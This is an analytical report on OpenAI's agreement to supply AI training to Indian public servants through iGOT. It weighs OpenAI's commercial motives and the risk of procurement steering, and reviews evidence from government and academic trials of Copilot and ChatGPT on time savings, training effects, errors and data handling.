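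India gives OpenAI a very large number of users. The company had more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users there in February 2026, and the number of people using ChatGPT in India doubled in the year to October, according to Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026). Raji, who oversees the technology behind OpenAI's applications, said that its products reached more than 1.2 billion people a week worldwide. The company is considering a separate Indian version of its products, designed more for voice, Android phones and patchy internet connections.

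Many Indian users probably bring OpenAI little money. It introduced its low-priced Go plan in India before other countries, and Raji said advertising could help support the free version. Companies and governments can pay much more per user.

The memorandum is therefore probably worth more to OpenAI as a way to build good relationships with government departments than as a source of new users. iGOT's 17 million registered users equal about a sixth of the February figure, and many of them probably use ChatGPT already. If one in a hundred of these officials had a licence at the $15 monthly fee that OpenAI normally charges American governments, the total would be about $31 million a year, though an Indian price would probably be much lower.

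One month of the American licence costs about as much as the cabinet set aside to train one central employee for five years. Free courses fit easily within Mission Karmayogi's budget, but paid ChatGPT accounts for most officials would not, which makes access a difficult question for the government.

OpenAI has also prepared for customers who want their data kept in India. In February 2026, eight months before the memorandum, it agreed to become the first customer of HyperVault, TCS's data-centre business, starting with 100 megawatts of capacity that could grow to 1 gigawatt. OpenAI wrote that the deal would let its most advanced models run in India and meet the requirements of "mission-critical and government workloads".

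In November OpenAI began processing some requests inside India, according to Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026). The service is for businesses and developers who use the model GPT-6 Luna through the API. It would help a department building its own tool under Indian data storage rules, but would not by itself change where OpenAI processes a clerk's conversations in an ordinary ChatGPT account.

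The Tata group has an agreement with OpenAI and plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to its employees, starting with hundreds of thousands at TCS, which also works on government systems such as Odisha's. In June 2026 TCS became a partner of Anthropic as well, according to India Education Diary's *TCS and Anthropic launch Global Premier Partnership to drive Enterprise AI scaling* (2026). TCS therefore has a commercial reason to offer clients either company's models.

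Pragya Misra spoke for OpenAI about the memorandum, and less than four weeks later, on 17 November, she announced that she would head its business development for India and South Asia. She had joined in April 2024 as the company's first employee in India, when much of the work was building relationships and dealing with policy and government, according to Rediff's *Pragya Misra To Lead OpenAI's Business Development In India* (2026). She now calls India "ChatGPT's largest country".

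Her move puts someone with close government contacts in charge of winning business, but it does not show that OpenAI meant the memorandum as a step towards a sale. When she described the new role, she stressed helping businesses and widening access rather than selling to ministries.

### The case for training by the company that makes the tool

OpenAI's main argument is practical. When it announced the American agreement, it wrote that public servants should help shape how governments use AI, and that this starts with giving them good tools. It cited examples such as Georgia's Department of Revenue, where the time to digitise a tax form fell from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. Because OpenAI chose these examples, they are poor evidence of what an average office would gain, but they do show the kind of specific task a company's engineers could help with.

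The maker of an AI tool also knows about changes to it before anyone else. Lessons written by others can become outdated, like the iGOT course that still refers to Google Bard. But a company may have little reason to teach the weaknesses of its own tool, or to tell officials when a rival's chatbot or an ordinary spreadsheet would do the job better. Odisha's plan to teach officials where to be careful partly addresses this problem. Pairing OpenAI's lessons with Indian ones on errors and confidential files would do more.

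Free material is also attractive because the government can put the savings toward translation, Indian examples or classroom sessions. Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing service, made a related argument for cheap access in GSA's announcement, saying that agencies had wanted to "try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition". After using a tool for a year, an office knows much more about what it needs than it would from a sales presentation.

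But an office that tries one company's tool learns little about the alternatives. By the time it starts paying, its staff have habits, saved instructions and perhaps internal systems built around that tool. Stanton responds by pointing to competition, since GSA has invited other AI companies to offer their own deals. Competition will work less well if most agencies keep the first tool they try instead of comparing several.

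Supporters of the Indian memorandum can point out that iGOT already has many suppliers of AI courses, including Microsoft. This is a good answer to the fear that OpenAI could control what the platform teaches, but it is less reassuring for an official who takes only one AI course and so learns from only one supplier.

### The case against it

One concern, which Blake raised about the Academy, is that people will prefer the tools they learned on. This concern applies mostly to the courses on building software with OpenAI's tools, which few officials need.

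A more serious version of the worry concerns government procurement. Suppose a state's IT department wants an AI assistant for 5,000 clerks. The official who writes the specification has taken only an OpenAI course, and describes the features of ChatGPT because those are the ones he knows. Even if nobody is corrupt and the department holds an open competition that follows every rule, the specification still suits one bidder.

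Open tenders, outside technical reviewers and requirements based on results can reduce the risk. For example, a department could ask for a tool that summarises 100 sample pension files with few errors, and test every bidder on the same files. Training officials on at least two products before they write a specification would also help. These precautions cost little, so the procurement worry justifies managing training by companies more carefully, but not refusing it.

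Dependence on foreign companies is harder to deal with. Álvaro Soto, director of Chile's National Center of Artificial Intelligence, has argued that Latin America should take part in AI by "developing its own technology". His centre coordinated Latam-GPT, a regional model meant to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology, according to IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026). Nine months after the model's launch, Chile's science ministry signed with OpenAI. A government can develop domestic technology and also work with foreign companies, but the domestic technology will weaken if officials never use it.

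In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most powerful models (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026, *Explained*). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down everywhere for almost three weeks. Storing data in India would not have protected an Indian department from losing access, because the order restricted who could use the models, not where data was stored.

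Some customers coped by switching providers. Aishwarya Lakshmi T reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its Claude traffic to the Chinese company DeepSeek. An Indian ministry would find that much harder, especially the finance ministry, which has specifically told its staff to avoid DeepSeek. The American government had to change even more abruptly in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

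Training courses alone create very little dependence on an AI company. If ChatGPT were unavailable for three weeks, a clerk who had learned to draft letters with it could write them by hand or use another chatbot, but a pension office that had connected an AI assistant to its files and cut its staff would struggle to do its work. This difference is a reason to teach officials general skills on several tools, and to require a backup before any department relies on one company's model for a public service.

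A government can still act against a company it buys from. California accepted the same no-fee, half-price terms from OpenAI in December 2026 while its attorney general was suing the company, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants*.

### Evidence of steering

Odisha is the best Indian test, because its agreement linked training to a possible product. About four months later, the state's technology agency, the Odisha Computer Application Centre, published *Selection of System Integrator for Implementation, Operation & Maintenance* (2026), which invited bids for an AI tool for 100 officials. The tool would search government data, carry out research tasks and connect to e-Office, the electronic file system, where it would read files and write back summaries and recommendations. Data and processing would have to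 stay in Odisha, and the supplier could not log or use the state's data.

The specification for this tool does not name OpenAI, ChatGPT or any other model. The state would have had little reason to invite bids if the December agreement had already settled the choice of supplier. But this tool may be separate from the ChatGPT-based assistant, so the tender is only moderate evidence against steering.

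The tender may not be neutral, though. It specifies "VPC-SC", apparently an abbreviation for a Google Cloud product, to keep the service within the state's network. It also requires the models behind a separate website chatbot to come through the cloud provider's own AI platform. That favours large cloud companies, and OpenAI would have to supply the state through one of them. Whoever wrote the specification may have borrowed from Google's documents. That would be an example of the supplier influence that critics fear, but it would benefit Google, and nothing in the tender connects it with training.

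Odisha has since turned to Indian companies as well. According to *Odisha Enters a New Era of AI and Digital Innovation*, from the Chief Minister's Office, the state announced partnerships with the IT company HCLTech and with Sarvam AI, the maker of Indus, including a 7.3 billion rupee investment in a technology centre in Bhubaneswar. Maharashtra's choice of Indus also suggests that ChatGPT's popularity in India does not determine what states buy.

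The American record fits the worry better. OpenAI offered ChatGPT almost free, over a million government employees gained access, and agencies that want to keep it now pay for usage. Stanton called paid usage "the next logical step". But the same thing would have happened if agencies had stayed because they found the tool useful. The training also came with nearly free access, which probably affected their choices much more than an introductory course did.

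No one can measure whether OpenAI's courses on iGOT influence what departments buy until officials have taken them. Karmayogi Bharat could then compare the AI tools each department buys with the courses its staff took beforehand. If departments where many staff took OpenAI's courses wrote more specifications that only ChatGPT could meet, that would be good evidence that the courses steered purchasing. The government already holds the training records, and many of the tenders are public.

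## What trials show about AI tools and training for public servants

Karmayogi Bharat and OpenAI hope that officials will turn AI training into "better public outcomes". For that to happen, an official has to finish a course, use an AI tool at work, save time with it and use that time to improve a service. There is fairly good evidence that AI tools save time on documents, and in one good experiment a short training session led more people to use a tool. There is very little evidence that the saved time improves services. None of these studies covers Indian officials, many of whom would have only free personal accounts rather than the paid ones used in the government trials.

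### What officials in Britain and Pennsylvania reported

From October to December 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 employees in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that 7,115 users answered a survey near the end of the trial and estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, equivalent to 13 working days a year. Most (82%) did not want to go back to working without Copilot. The trial had no comparison group, and the time savings were users' own estimates.

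One of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, also ran its own evaluation and published less favourable results in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70% to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of staff. It asked all licence holders to keep a diary of their Copilot tasks for a week, and 300 did so. They reported saving an adjusted average of 1.3 hours when drafting a document and 0.2 hours when writing an email, but losing 0.6 hours when scheduling meetings. On an average working day, only 30% of licence holders used Copilot.

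Pennsylvania's pilot is closest to the Indian plan, because OpenAI ran some of the training. The state gave ChatGPT Enterprise to 175 volunteers from 14 agencies during a year-long pilot that ended in March 2025. Nearly half had never used ChatGPT. Participants could attend OpenAI's live workshops and prompt-writing sessions, and could get help at weekly "office hours". In the exit survey, they estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and saved 95 minutes, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania's Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025).

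ChatGPT was probably not nearly four times as useful as Copilot. The British survey asked people to choose from ranges of time saved, and the analysts counted every answer above an hour as 60 minutes, so the average could not have reached Pennsylvania's 95 minutes. Pennsylvania's participants were all volunteers, and the state warned that people who had stopped using ChatGPT may have ignored its surveys.

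Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) improved on these designs by also surveying staff without Copilot. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared 1,716 users with 2,535 non-users, adjusted for differences such as grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Staff still reported their own times, and licences went to people who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them. The trial also left out frontline staff, such as those in job centres, whereas frontline workers make up a large part of iGOT's audience.

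### A randomised trial at a central bank

The Central Bank of Ireland ran a more rigorous test with 143 of its staff. Each person chose a document task or a data task, and the bank then randomly gave some of them an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The graders did not know who had used it.

In the document task, staff answered questions about an insurance company's report. Those with the tool took 33 minutes on average, against 50 for the others, and their answers scored 17% higher, as Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) reported in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*. People who had done badly on an earlier test without AI gained the most. The tool helped when the answer was in one section of the report, but its users did worse on questions that required combining facts from throughout the report. Answering questions about a thick pension file often requires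 combining facts in this way, because a note on one page may overrule a letter on another.

The tool lowered scores on the data task. Staff who used it to analyse a set of insurance data scored 32.3 out of 40, compared with 36.5 for those working in Excel, and were not significantly faster.

### Does training make a difference?

The Government Digital Service called training "essential" and found that professions less familiar with AI saved less time. But familiarity may not be the cause, since people who already like AI may both learn more about it and use it more. To isolate the effect of training, researchers have to give everyone the same tool and train only some of them.

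*Training for Technology* (Chen and Bao, 2026) reports a trial with 164 law students taking an exam. One group had no AI, another could use a language model, and a third could use it after about ten minutes of training. The model was used by 41% of the trained students, compared with 26% of those given access alone. The trained group also scored 0.27 grade points higher than the group with access alone, roughly a third of a letter grade. Access without training did not improve results.

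Training seems to have worked mainly by getting more students to try the tool, rather than by making existing users better at it, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. This is encouraging for a one-hour introductory course, but the students had a suitable task and a permitted tool available immediately. An official might have to wait weeks for both, and finance ministry employees are instructed not to use ChatGPT on office computers.

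The content of the training matters too. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Copilot. One group learned about Copilot's features, while the other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" and to improve its answers through several rounds of requests. The second group's best documents were better than the first group's best. However, the first group worked in the morning and the second in the afternoon, so the time of day might explain some of the difference. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

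In the same experiment, the afternoon group had to follow a fixed routine for working with Copilot in pairs. They produced fewer documents, of lower quality, than pairs who worked however they liked. Many in the afternoon group could not connect to their partner or ended up using Copilot separately.

Staff at the Department for Business and Trade who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were more satisfied with it than the rest. Attendance at formal sessions was barely related to satisfaction, and interviewees often found those sessions too general for their jobs. Keen users probably teach themselves more, so this does not prove that self-teaching works better. Most users at the Department for Work and Pensions learned by trial and error or from colleagues, and wanted training for their specific role. Learners may well have the same complaint about OpenAI Academy's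 general courses.

Officials can learn from an online course. In *Training Minds, Shaping Policies*, Márquez and Scartascini (2026) studied one on behavioural economics for officials in Latin America and the Caribbean. They randomly assigned participants to take a seven-question test either before or after the course. Those who took it afterwards scored 0.87 standard deviations higher, so a typical official in that group would outscore about four in five of those who took it beforehand. That is a large effect, but the test did not measure the quality of officials' later decisions at work.

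It is less certain that people who learn with a chatbot can use what they learned without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Franco and colleagues gave 572 students at the University of Nottingham a short lesson in Esperanto. Some could then practise with ChatGPT, some had ChatGPT and brief written advice on using it to learn, and the rest could only browse the web. On a test without AI, neither ChatGPT group did better than the group that browsed the web, and the written advice did not help. An official who asks a chatbot about pension rules every day may similarly get through the work without learning the rules.

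### Why self-reported time savings can mislead

People who report a time saving have to guess how long the task would have taken without the tool. They may guess too high if they enjoy using the tool or want to keep their licence for it. British government programmers reported that AI coding assistants saved them 56 minutes a day, but the official report on that trial warned that optimism might have inflated the figure, according to Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*.

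The Department for Business and Trade checked its diary results by watching 11 people work, some with Copilot and some without. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with more than 41 for the others. But they took about four and a half minutes longer to analyse data in Excel and produced worse results, even though diary keepers had reported saving time on data analysis. Eleven people are too few to be conclusive, but the Irish trial found the same weakness with a much larger group.

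The department also adjusted for work that had no use, counting time as lost when staff threw away what Copilot produced or did a task only because they had Copilot. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 and turned a 1.5-hour saving on making images into a half-hour loss.

Multiplying the British figure of 26 minutes a day by iGOT's 17 million registered users would give about 7.4 million hours a day, equal to the work of 920,000 people on eight-hour days. The table shows the total under more realistic assumptions.

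| Assumption added at each step | Officials | Equivalent full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Every registered user saves 26 minutes a day | 17,000,000 | 920,000 |
| One in five finishes an AI course | 3,400,000 | 184,000 |
| Half of those have suitable desk work and an approved tool | 1,700,000 | 92,000 |
| 41% of those use the tool, as in Chen and Bao's trained group | 697,000 | 38,000 |
| 26% would have used it without training, so only the extra users count | 255,000 | 14,000 |
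| The saving is 19 minutes, as at the Department for Work and Pensions | 255,000 | 10,000 |

The final figure is about 1% of the first. The one-in-five figure is close to the share of users who took an AI course in the learning week of April 2026. The assumption that half have suitable work and an approved tool is a guess, and could easily be too high. On the same assumptions, a single course with 300,000 learners would save the equivalent of about 900 full-time staff. That would still be a good result for free lessons, if the officials used the time well.

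The estimate could also be too low, because it leaves out any improvement among people who already used a chatbot. But a large Danish study gives another reason for caution. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* reports that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces and found that AI users saved about 3% of their time. That is around 14 minutes of an eight-hour day, and pay and working hours barely changed.

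### Errors and confidential data

Two of the main reasons to train officials are to stop them from passing on a chatbot's mistakes and from giving it confidential information. The trials show that both risks are real, but they do not show that training reduces them.

In Pennsylvania, one participant asked ChatGPT for relevant legal cases, checked them, and found that they either did not exist or did not contain the law it described. When the participant pointed this out, ChatGPT apologised, but its answers on legal questions were still "almost never correct". At the Department for Business and Trade, 22% of people who kept diaries had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, 43% had not, and 11% were unsure. Some of the 43% may have received false information and missed it.

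About half the times staff used Copilot to write an email or summarise a meeting, they spent less time checking the result than they would have spent checking their own work. Less checking may be reasonable for a two-line email, but it is risky for the minutes of a meeting that decides someone's benefits.

The ability to check an answer seems to affect how much people gain from AI. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Bharat Anand, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people studied a technical subject with or without a language model. The model improved results on average, but much more for people who were good at getting useful answers from it, filtering them and verifying them. Grades and previous knowledge did not predict who would benefit. Anand recommends short training in these skills. The experiment supports teaching them, but does not show that a short course is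 enough to make someone good at them.

There is even less evidence on how staff handle confidential data. Some Copilot users at the Department for Business and Trade had not read the security guidance or felt it was not relevant to their role. Others were so worried about sensitive information that they avoided Copilot when they could have used it. No one interviewed reported breaking the rules, but few people would admit that to their own employer.

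Many public workers elsewhere also lack guidance. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports a March 2025 survey of 3,362 public workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. More than half said they did not have enough guidance. In the EU, 65% of respondents used generative AI at work, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. The survey probably overstates use because it recruited people online, but it suggests that many officials start using chatbots before receiving any training.

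Karmayogi Bharat could test at little cost whether a course helps officials use AI more safely. It could offer the course to 1,000 clerks and choose at random which 500 take it first. Before the other 500 start, it could give all 1,000 the same fictional pension file, with invented bank details and a made-up Aadhaar number, and ask them to prepare a reply with an approved chatbot. Comparing how many clerks in each group typed in the private details, and how many missed a false order number planted in a draft, would show far more than a multiple-choice test.

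### From saved time to better service

None of the government trials measured whether citizens waited less or received fewer wrong decisions. The Government Digital Service could not establish how people spent the time they saved. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade said they moved to more valuable work, while others went to training sessions or took a walk at lunchtime. These may be good uses of the time, but citizens would not notice them. Colleagues without Copilot had not seen any improvement in productivity among those who had it. The department also found no robust evidence that productivity had improved, though measuring this was not its main aim.

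Esnaashari and colleagues found a similar gap. Of the AI users in their survey, 79% said AI had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had increased what was expected of them at work. More than 70% of those using generative AI wrote emails with it, while working directly with the public was among the least common uses. Better emails can still help the public indirectly, for example by explaining clearly which certificate is missing.

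In a more concrete example, Pennsylvania's staff used ChatGPT to help reduce the state's 93 IT policies (more than 500 pages) to 34 policies. Companies that supply the state now have fewer rules to read. But the state chose this example itself, and it is unclear how much longer the job would have taken without ChatGPT.

In India, the most direct evidence that training improves a service is still the Puducherry police survey, which did not involve AI. A trial planned in Sri Lanka is more relevant. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their plans for experiments, it was due to start in August 2026 with 94 mid-level and senior officials who write or review policy documents, half of them in a control group. Another 47 officials will volunteer for a programme that combines an AI platform with training.

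The researchers planned to examine the policy documents but dropped this measure shortly before the study began. They will now measure officials' attitudes, how they say they use evidence and how much they use the platform, so even a positive result would not show whether the documents improved. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) has planned experiments that should be more informative on this point because they would measure the quality and bias of public servants' work with AI. The bank intends to use the results in its digital skills programmes.

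### What older trials can still tell us

The government trials and the Irish experiment tested tools from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are much more capable. Two experiments with law students at the University of Minnesota show how quickly results can change. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that in a later trial with about 100 students, newer tools produced better work than earlier models and raised overall performance by nearly 60%.

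The poor results on data analysis in Dublin and London are therefore the most likely to be out of date. A current tool could probably also save more time on long documents than the tools in the older trials did.

The trials' findings about people should last longer. Pennsylvania's participants expected to use ChatGPT for six kinds of task on average but reported using it for only half as many, partly because they forgot about it or found it hard to change their habits. With a better model, people would still have to remember to use it, and clerks would still need to know which files their department allows them to put into it. A better model may also make checking harder to sustain, since someone who has seen 50 correct drafts in a row is likely to read the next one less carefully.

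The effect of training may also change as more people use AI. Training helped Chen and Bao's students mainly by getting more of them to try the tool. In Britain, Esnaashari and colleagues' surveys found that the share of public workers using generative AI rose from 22% in 2023 to 55% in 2025. If Indian officials are taking up chatbots at a similar rate, fewer will need persuading to try them, and an introductory course's lessons on checking answers and protecting files will matter more than those on getting started.
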